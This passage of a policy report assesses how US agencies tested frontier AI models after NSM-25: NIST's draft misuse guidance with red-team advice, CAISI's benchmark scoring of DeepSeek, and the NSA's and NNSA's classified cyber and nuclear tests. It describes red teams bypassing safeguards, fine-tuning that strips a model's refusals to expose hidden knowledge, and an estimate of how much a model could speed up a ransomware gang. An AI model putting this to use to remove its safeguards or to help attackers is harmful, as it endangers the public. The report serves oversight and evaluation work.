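| C. Mitigations | Six kinds, from filtering training data to stopping development | Detailed |
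| D. Testing mitigations | Instructions for red teams that try to bypass safeguards | Detailed |
| E. Managing risk over a model's life | Seven objectives, from forecasting abilities before training to responding to misuse after release | Detailed, but only for deliberate misuse |

The draft is clearly weakest on Topic B. It addresses intimate images of real people, which are a form of harassment, but offers little help to developers worried about cloned voices or fake accounts. For risks outside its scope, it refers readers to older NIST guidance, including the agency's general framework for managing AI risks.

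The advice on topic D is much more practical. The institute wants companies to choose red-team members who have no incentive to fail, and to give them at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. If real attackers would have more time or skill than the red team, the company should compensate by giving the team extra access or an easier task. The company should also consider waiving its terms of service for testers so that they don't risk legal trouble.

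### A worked example: a ransomware gang

The draft's method starts with a threat profile, which sets out who might misuse a model, for what task, in what way, and how that would cause harm. The institute advises developers to write these profiles before training a model, based on the abilities they expect it to have. A profile for cybercrime, put together from the draft's advice, might look like this:

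| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal gang that uses off-the-shelf hacking tools and wants ransom money |
| Task | Finding vulnerabilities in victims' software |
| Way of using the model | The gang gives the model code to search, which saves its members time |
| Harm | The gang attacks more organisations with the same number of people |

The developer then estimates how much harm the model would add to what such gangs already do. Suppose that searching for vulnerabilities takes 20% of a gang's time and the model could do all of it. Each attack would then take 80% as long, so the gang could attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If attacks of this kind cost victims $1 billion a year, the extra risk would be 0.25 × $1 billion, or $250 million. (The 20% and the 1.25 come from the draft, while the $1 billion is only an illustration.)

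A model might also make each attack more likely to succeed, or enable more people to attack. If success rates rose by 10% and the number of attackers by 20%, total harm would be 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65 times the original. The institute warns that the real relationships are more complicated. The effect would be smaller if the extra targets were harder to break into than the usual ones, and larger if cheaper attacks attracted new criminals.

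The matching test can start with an inexpensive version. The developer plants known vulnerabilities in sample programs, asks the model to find them and automatically checks its answers against the list. If the model finds almost none, even with good tools and prompts, it probably can't search for vulnerabilities for the gang. If it finds many, the institute recommends a more precise and expensive test.

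The best choice here would be an uplift study, in which one group does a task with the model's help and another does it without. The difference in time between the groups is the input for the calculation. The developer could not work out how many hours a criminal would save from a score of 70% on planted vulnerabilities.

Biology needs a different approach because a realistic test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus would itself be dangerous. The institute suggests testing with a harmless virus that is technically similar. A developer with less money could compare its model with one that others have already tested in a laboratory. If the new model does much worse on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, it probably adds less risk than the older one.

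Finally, the developer tests its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or delay it. The institute suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release. But it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could both estimate the remaining risk at $250 million, and one could release its model while the other held back. Voluntary guidance could hardly impose a common limit, but without one, a company can follow every step and still release a model most people would consider too dangerous.

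### The final version never appeared

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, which left the institute 38 days to finish the guidance on time. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the institute's updates includes the second draft but no final version. Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks technology regulation, also lists nothing after the comment period closed. Guidance for developers has to be public, so the institute almost certainly never issued a final version.

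It is unclear why the work stopped. The draft cites three legal bases, and Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, five days after the institute published the draft. The other two, NSM-25 and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, remained in force. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February without closing the consultation early, so the new administration did not cancel the project immediately. The departures that spring and the institute's new priorities are plausible reasons, but nobody has confirmed them.

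This failure may have affected other agencies too. Under subsection 3.3(g)(iii), any agency that built certain biological or chemical models for public use had to adopt the institute's guidance on those risks "after the publication" of that guidance, so if releasing a draft does not count as publication, this duty never began.

The institute eventually finished some guidance for developers on a different kind of danger. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security.) The practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding to them, recovering from them and reporting them, including to the government.

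The practices deal with agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to. The main definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed an agent to take, so it does not cover the ransomware gang. AI 800-1, by contrast, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. Together they would cover much more of topic E than either does alone, but one is still a draft.

The institute is consulting again on topic A. Its November 2026 draft on measuring uplift is open for comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. The institute recommended uplift studies in AI 800-1 more than two years earlier.

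The guidance tasking counts as partly carried out. Before the deadline, the institute published detailed advice on four of the five topics, and any developer could use it. But Biden told the institute to "issue" guidance, and this advice was a draft open for comment, so developers could not be sure whether it would change. A stricter reader could fairly conclude that the institute did not carry out the tasking at all. The two 2026 documents do not change this assessment, because the institute published them after Trump had rescinded the memorandum.

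### What benchmarks are, and what existed by the deadline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same tasks, so their scores can be compared, at least if the testers give each model similar tools and computing time. In subsection 3.3(e)(iii) of the memorandum, Biden asked the institute for "benchmarks or other methods" to assess what AI systems can and cannot do in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. The institute could add other abilities relevant to national security or public safety.

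Little of this was public by the deadline of 22 April 2025. The institute had used public benchmarks in its pre-release tests of models, and its draft guidance cites MMLU and GPQA as examples of question-and-answer tests. But NIST's list of updates includes no document from that period recommending methods for all four subjects. The institute's first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was published under the name Lutnick gave the office in June 2025, so it came at least six weeks after the deadline.

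A later evaluation shows the institute's method most clearly. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and compared it with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the nine, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and the institute's own PortBench, used tasks that were not public. PortBench tests rewriting software tools in a different programming language.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
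|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | No score | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
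| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The institute also built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. DeepSeek's score of 32% is partly an estimate, because the institute ran the model on only some of the challenges and inferred its results on the rest.

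DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one science test. It did much worse on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. The mathematics tests are close to useless for ranking these models, because every score is at least 90%.

### How nine scores became one

To combine the results, the institute borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

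p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The institute's software adjusted the abilities and difficulties until the predicted probabilities fitted the results as closely as possible. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that attempted different tasks, whereas a simple average would favour a model given easier ones. The institute's chart of progress over time includes 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

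The institute then converted the abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), Opus would have about a 75% chance (3 to 1). GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek's model and would have about a 93% chance on the same task.

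These predictions show a weakness of the method. The formula assumes that a stronger model is more likely to solve every task, but DeepSeek's model was better than Opus at mathematics and worse at hacking. A single number cannot express both facts, so anyone worried about a particular danger should look at the separate scores.

The weighting also affects the result. The institute gave each of the five subjects equal weight and divided it equally among the benchmarks within a subject. If only the nine benchmarks in the table were counted, the single hacking test and the single abstract reasoning test would each make up a fifth of the result, while each mathematics contest would make up about 7%. DeepSeek's model did badly on both the hacking and abstract reasoning tests. A different but equally reasonable choice of subjects could have put it closer to Opus.

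CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. One possible explanation for the difference is that the model was trained on public benchmarks, which is harder to do with non-public tasks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which reduces the suspicion that it picked ones that made DeepSeek look bad. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond.

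These results still call for caution, because outsiders can't check a score on a secret test and the institute had not yet published a full description of PortBench. The institute was also not a disinterested judge of Chinese models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and protecting American AI among the institute's focus areas. However, the cost comparison suggests that the institute was not simply looking for faults, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks with usable cost data.

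The institute has since published posts on its website about two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Z.ai released the newer one, GLM-5.3, in mid-August 2026, so the institute had not completely stopped publishing evaluations.

### From choosing benchmarks to running them well

The benchmark tasking counts as carried out, about a year late. By May 2026, five weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum, the institute had a working method that covered all four of Biden's subjects and had developed two of the benchmarks itself. The evidence for the work is firm because the institute published the scores and the formula, but nothing in the evaluation connects it to NSM-25. The institute may have been following the Action Plan's instructions on Chinese models instead. The memorandum let the institute "develop or recommend" benchmarks, so developing some was enough, though a reader who thinks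 Biden wanted a list of benchmarks for other people to use would call the tasking partly carried out.

The institute has also written about how to run benchmarks properly, which may be more useful than a list that would soon be out of date. It acknowledged on its website that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measure, let alone show that the measurement is valid. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agents.

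A related publication on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the federal government. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 90%, but its accuracy on similar questions could easily be 86% or 94%. The one-point difference between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond may therefore be due to chance.

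NIST has since taken two approaches to keeping tests useful. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If NIST can keep those data private, developers will find it harder to train their models on the answers. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes the other approach, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own needs. A hospital or a bank would learn more from such a test than from a model's score on olympiad problems, but would find it harder to compare its results with those of other organisations.

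## The National Security Agency's classified cyber tests

When the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for hacking ability, it used puzzles that anyone could download. Biden also assigned classified tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Within the agency, the AI Security Center (AISC) was responsible for the tests. The center was a year old and already had a different job.

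### A centre for protecting AI systems

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI security centre on 28 September 2023, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Defense One (2023) reported that an NSA study had concluded that the agency needed to pay more attention to securing AI. Defence suppliers and the operators of national security systems were acquiring more AI, and Nakasone expected adversaries to look for weaknesses in it.

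Nakasone put the AI Security Center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* describes the Collaboration Center as an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates. That makes it easy to invite engineers without security clearances, but classified tests presumably have to take place elsewhere.

The centre was meant to do some testing from the start, though for another purpose. The Washington Times (2023) described it as the agency's main hub for examining and testing AI, and Government Technology's *US spy agency to create AI security center, official announces* listed "evaluation methodology" among its responsibilities. Both articles described its aim as helping national security agencies adopt AI safely. Nakasone also wanted the centre to help companies protect their intellectual property,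 according to The Record.

The unit's current web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, gives the unit a new name but much the same mission. The agency defines the work as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A foreign spy might corrupt a model's training data, trick the model into leaking secrets or steal the model itself. These are all attacks on AI systems, whereas Biden's tasking required the centre to study AI as a possible weapon.

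Congress gave the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a legal basis two months after Biden signed NSM-25, but the law does not mention testing models for hacking ability. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, carries the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The centre must write guidance on preventing attacks against AI systems and promote their secure use by national security agencies and defence suppliers. It may also perform any other functions the NSA's director considers appropriate, which is broad enough to cover such testing, though a director can drop a discretionary function without asking Congress.

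An earlier Senate version came closer to the memorandum. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) would have required the centre to coordinate with the institute and to run a test bed where outside researchers could study companies' private models with the companies' consent. Neither provision is in the section that Congress passed.

### What the NSA had to build

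Subsection 3.3(f)(ii) of the memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop "the capability to perform rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models. The tests had to measure the models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate" offensive cyber threats and assess how much their misuse could speed up offensive operations. Because detecting threats is a defensive skill, the tests were also to cover a model's usefulness to defenders.

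Biden did not limit these tests to frontier or unreleased models, so the NSA could have downloaded a Chinese model with published weights and built its tests around that without asking any company for help. It needed consent only to test a private model. Unlike the institute, the NSA could not have blamed uncooperative companies if it missed the deadline.

The tasking calls for rapid tests, and a developer may be only weeks from release, so the NSA needs its targets, tools and scoring software ready before a model arrives. The memorandum sets no time limit for a test.

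Systematic testing means giving every model the same targets, tools, time and number of attempts. If a model breaks into a practice network and deletes files, the testers have to restore the network exactly before the next model tries. Otherwise, if the next model does worse, they can't tell whether it is weaker or had a harder task.

Classified testing requires cleared staff, a secure facility and a way to bring in the model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls or running a version inside a government environment. If the NSA used the company's service, asking about a flaw known only to the NSA could reveal it to the company.

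Before giving the NSA a copy of its model to run on government computers, a company would want to know who can use it, whether the agency may modify it and when the agency will delete it. Biden told the Energy Department to prepare for such transfers but gave the NSA no similar instruction.

Measuring how much a model speeds up a cyber operation may be the hardest part of the NSA's task. An experienced team might need 40 days for an operation: 20 to find a flaw in the target's software, 10 to turn it into a working attack and 10 to move through the network undetected. A model that finds flaws ten times as fast would cut the first stage to 2 days and the whole operation to 22, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. A benchmark for finding flaws would show the tenfold improvement, but the memorandum calls for measuring the effect on the whole operation.

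### What secrecy adds to a test

By 2026 the public tests had become too easy. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete all 40 of the Cybench challenges that the institute had used in 2024. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that one red-teaming company had concluded by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". That company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells its own form of testing, but a benchmark can't show whether a new model is better than one that already gets full marks.

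Secrecy is only one way to make a test harder. The same company wanted longer attacks in environments that resemble real business networks, and a measure of the effort or cost involved, all of which testers can provide without classified information. The British institute, for example, built a complex practice network, which a version of GPT-5.5 later solved.

The NSA can test models in ways that civilian testers can't. It can copy the layout and defences of a military network that it may not describe in public. It can include flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet. It can also compare a model's methods with those it has watched foreign hackers use. If Russian intelligence already has a better tool for some task, a model that does the task moderately well adds little to the danger from Russia, though it might add a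 great deal to the danger from a criminal gang.

The main drawback of classified testing is the loss of outside scrutiny. The institute published its o1 results in enough detail for readers to notice that it had given two different figures for the same test. A similar error in a classified report might go unnoticed for years, because few people would see it and fewer would have time to check. Outside researchers also can't repeat the test to find out whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor prompting. The developer may learn only that its model is dangerous, and its engineers can't do much with that information if the task is secret.

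Published civilian tests could partly make up for this by giving outsiders something to compare with official warnings. But in June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the institute, too, had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### What the public record contains

The centre's guidance is the clearest public record of its work. In May 2025 it released joint advice on securing the data that developers use to train and run AI systems, according to the NSA. That December the agency joined Australian and other partners in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It also worked with NIST on the October 2026 practices for handling incidents with AI agents.

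This work falls under a different part of the memorandum, subsection 3.3(h)(ii), in which Biden told the NSA and other agencies to publish unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities where appropriate. The documents show that the centre was still active after the 120-day deadline, but not that anyone there was testing models, since a team can write good advice on protecting training data without testing whether a model can attack a network.

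Congress, too, has mostly added to the centre's protective work. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the centre to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. While preparing that guidance, the director may work with willing companies on model safety and security, and may lend them computing resources. This cooperation could include testing, but the provision does not require it.

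Changes in the agency's leadership do little to explain what happened by the deadline, because General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, was still director when he spoke at a Senate hearing on 25 March 2025, a month after the 120 days ran out (Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*). By April 2026 he was the agency's "former head" (Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*).

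His successor, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In 2026 Rudd set up a task force from both organisations to work out how to run commercial models safely on highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that most of the task force's technical expertise would come from the AISC. Those specialists would have less time to test models for dangers to the public.

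The centre's budget is secret. Senator Mark Warner said in December 2024 that new legislation would provide more resources to develop the centre (MLex, *Senator Warner lauds US funding to fight cyber, AI threats*, 2024). The government requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence programmes in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the details are in a classified annex. The NSA has access to far more money than the institute, which has $10 million a year, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it pays for testing AI models.

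The earliest evidence that the NSA had advanced models to test dates from 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that both the NSA and the institute had access to Mythos Preview by late April. Access alone does not show whether the NSA was testing the model, using it to defend networks or learning to attack with it.

An exercise with Mythos on classified government systems is more informative. Senator Warner told a congressional hearing, citing NSA director Rudd, that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems in hours, not weeks. That comparison is close to the measure of acceleration that Biden wanted. But this is Warner's summary of what Rudd told him, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* relayed from the Associated Press.

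The exercise was also meant to find and fix weaknesses in government systems, so it tested those systems as much as the model. A high success rate could mean that Mythos was exceptionally good or that the defences were poor. To tell which, the NSA would have to run older models against the same systems, and it is unclear from Warner's remark whether it did.

Trump gave the agency similar work in June 2026, three days before he rescinded NSM-25. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required the NSA and two departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days. The word "develop" is only weak evidence that the NSA had missed Biden's earlier deadline. If the NSA had met it, it should have had much of this process already, but Trump also wanted a threshold for identifying the most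 capable models, so the order could have been an instruction to extend an existing system.

Defense One reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. Anthropic had supplied Mythos Preview months earlier, so his silence is weak evidence of how much testing was going on.

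In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) made the much stronger claim that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article does not name its sources for this or say when the practice began. If it is right, the NSA was able to test models by the end of 2026, though it may have developed this capability under Trump's order.

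A few signs also suggest that the NSA cooperated with the institute. The NSA joined a testing task force the institute set up in November 2024, and the institute's 2026 agreements with developers let evaluators from other agencies take part. VandeHei reports that companies told both offices about their progress on the mathematics of breaking encryption. None of this shows whether the two offices designed the classified tests together, as the memorandum intended.

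No public evidence shows whether the NSA completed the 120-day tasking on time. It could have built the tests by 21 February 2025 without announcing them, but nothing described above dates a working system to before that day. Given the Mythos exercise, it is reasonable to guess that the NSA partly carried out the tasking about a year late, but one exercise with one model does not establish that it had a repeatable method.

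### Should an intelligence agency run these tests?

The best argument for choosing the NSA is that it already employs people who break into well-defended networks and people who protect them. They know which steps of an attack take experts the longest, and so where a model's help would matter most. The institute had found serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products with a tiny budget, so VandeHei overstates the case by calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. But the institute could not have assembled the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers in 120 days, or probably in several years.

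The encryption case shows how the NSA's expertise can help the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the institute that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all did. The NSA then published a warning and instructions for companies on upgrading their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat and do not affect newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

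The NSA also breaks codes and hacks foreign networks, so its operators may want the same capability that worries a safety tester. By June 2026, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the agency use Mythos in offensive operations (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). According to Defense One, the New York Times reported that the NSA was evaluating the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A House bill that would expand the AISC would also increase funding for frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov.

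This conflict could affect what happens after a test. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular email program. Telling the manufacturer would protect the program's users, while keeping quiet would let the NSA read foreign officials' email until somebody else found the flaw. The government already makes such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The Senate committee's bill would require the NSA's director to evaluate whether that process deals adequately with AI vulnerabilities and report to Congress. The director has an interest in the answer, but the report would at least create a record of the issue.

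Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to challenge a result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that under Trump's scheme the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Senators later asked the administration whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

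These complaints matter less for the 2024 design, because under NSM-25 a bad result led only to advice. Trump later gave the agency the power to decide which models cross his cyber threshold. VandeHei writes that the administration has since "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. An error in a classified test is much more serious if it can delay a product than if it produces a mistaken warning.

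Companies also have reasons to distrust the agency. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on some military uses. A developer in that position might worry that a model it lends for testing will be used in an operation it objects to. Even so, Anthropic has kept working with the NSA, and its rivals have shared sensitive findings too, though some developers may cooperate because they feel that refusing would be worse.

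Written limits on how the NSA may use a borrowed model would help. The Senate bill sets similar limits on a three-year programme in which the AISC would share threat intelligence with AI companies. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, trade secrets that companies shared would stay protected, and the NSA could not exclude a company for its political views. But the programme covers only suppliers to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it does not cover testing.

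Another part of the bill would revive the test bed that Congress left out in 2024, this time explicitly including tests before release. Academic and private researchers could use it for AI security work. They still wouldn't see the NSA's secret questions, but by testing the same models in other ways, they might notice when the agency's conclusions looked wrong.

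## The Energy Department's nuclear and radiological tests

The NSA can choose which of its hacking tests to keep secret, but Congress has already made most of that choice for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium and similar material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

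This makes even a simple test difficult. If a weapons designer asks a model to estimate some dimension of a bomb, just marking the answer correct can reveal a secret by confirming the estimate. So the people who write the questions and grade the answers may all need security clearances, even if the model's training data came entirely from the public internet.

In 1979, the government argued that the law applied even to a writer who had no clearance and had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. It went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the writer's article about how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question. A language model is also trained on many public sources and can combine information from them. If it produced a real design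 secret this way, its answer might be restricted data even though nobody had leaked anything.

The institute could have sought clearances for its staff, but it had no weapons designers. The Energy Department employs them, which is the obvious reason for Biden to have put it in charge of nuclear tests. Developers also needed the government's help. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes nuclear risks as hard for a private company to evaluate alone because the information is sensitive.

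The same secrecy has kept outsiders away from the subject. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna think tank VCDNP, found that AI developers and researchers had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, perhaps because progress seemed to require classified information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by studying an earlier step, the physical and cyber security of nuclear facilities and materials. That makes sense for terrorists, who can't build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, however good their instructions are. But a hostile government may already have the material and lack only part of the design, and studying the security of facilities would not show whether a model could supply that part.

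### What the NNSA had to build

In subsection 3.3(f)(iii) of the memorandum, Biden gave the Energy Department until 21 February 2025 to "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. Radiological risks include dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NNSA was to do most of the work, in close coordination with the institute and the NSA.

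The White House text is much more specific here than in the NSA's tasking. It lists four things that the NNSA's project had to include:

- infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, able to handle restricted data and secret threat information
- automated evaluations, which the NNSA would update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could probe a model
- legal and technical arrangements for moving models into the test facilities quickly and securely

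The two kinds of test complement each other. Software can run hundreds of questions on each new version of a model and compare the scores within hours, but it is limited to questions written in advance. A weapons designer can ask follow-up questions when an answer is partly correct.

The arrangements for moving models had to cover the government's own models, companies' private models, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The NNSA, like the NSA, could therefore have started testing without any company's help. For example, it could have tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B if it counted that as a frontier model.

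Biden also wanted tests of models "both without significant modifications" and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can teach it a subject or stop it from refusing requests. Tests of the unmodified model measure what an ordinary customer could get from it, while tests after fine-tuning come closer to measuring what a foreign intelligence service could get if it stole the weights.

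Suppose the NNSA asks a model 100 questions, and the model refuses 90 of them and answers 4 correctly. The low score could mean that the model knows very little or that it has good safeguards. If fine-tuning stops the refusals and the model then answers 55 correctly, it already had the knowledge. The safeguards kept that knowledge from ordinary users, but they would do little against someone who stole the model and could fine-tune it the same way.

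Fine-tuning can also mislead testers. If the NNSA trained the model on secret documents, a high score might only show that the model had learned the secrets from those documents. The testers would have to train it on material an adversary could plausibly have, or ask about things the documents did not contain. They would also have to keep the modified copy in a classified facility from then on.

### The 30-day clock

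The first evaluation was due by 22 April 2025, and no more than 30 days after the NNSA received the model "at an appropriate classification level". To have the full 30 days, the NNSA needed the model by 23 March. That left 30 days to obtain it after the deadline for developing the testing capability.

The 30 days exclude the time needed to agree terms with the developer, approve the software and install the model on a secure system. The wording is unclear about whether the limit also applied to later models, but the example below assumes that it did.

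| Date | Event | Day of the 30-day clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A company offers the NNSA an unreleased model | Not started |
| 1 April | The lawyers agree terms | Not started |
| 1 May | The NNSA has the model running on a classified system | 0 |
| 15 May | The company releases the model to the public | 14 |
| 31 May | The NNSA completes its evaluation | 30 |

In this case, the NNSA meets its deadline 91 days after the company's offer and 16 days after the model's public release. It would have complied fully, because Biden did not require it to test the model before its release.

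Installing an AI system on a classified network can be slow. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) reviews the contractor that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to the report, in the year to September 2025 the laboratory "made progress" on a dedicated AI system that would "eventually" move to its classified network. That system was for weapons research, not risk testing, but any model would face similar obstacles to entering a classified facility.

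A late test result is still useful if the company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can add safeguards for every customer at once. It cannot do this with an open-weight model.

### Two Claude models in a top secret environment

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, well before Biden assigned it this testing. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use.

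By November 2024 the pilot also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, the month of the capability deadline. Both models were public before the NNSA tested them, so the tests could not have served as a check before release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for almost five months when Anthropic disclosed the work.

Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, confirmed the collaboration to Axios and spoke of testing for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Anthropic later said the red-teaming lasted about a year, which would mean it ended around April 2025, when the first evaluation was due.

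Smith's part of the NNSA also had a written method for this work. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2024) credits the laboratory with a methodology for assessing how large language models affect the counterterrorism and counterproliferation mission. Livermore delivered it by the end of September 2024, a few weeks before Biden signed NSM-25.

A year later, the NNSA wrote that Livermore's experts had "helped shape a methodology that has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks". This praise comes from a review that determines how much of its fee the contractor earns, so someone at the NNSA had to judge the work. But the review does not list the models tested or specify whether the method was new or the one from 2024.

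The NNSA's two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, may have taken part. The public text on global nuclear security does not mention tests of AI models in either NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), which covers Los Alamos, or its *National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). But the NNSA blacked out parts of that text, including some of the "critical risk evaluations" that a Los Alamos team completed, so the omission is weak evidence that the laboratories did not take part.

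The evidence for the four parts of the capability is uneven:

| Part | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests | The NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment; nothing on unclassified tests |
| Automated evaluations | None, unless Livermore's method includes them |
| Interface for human testers | NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for about a year, so they had some way of doing it |
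| Moving models in | Worked for Anthropic's models; nothing on how quickly, or on other companies' private models |

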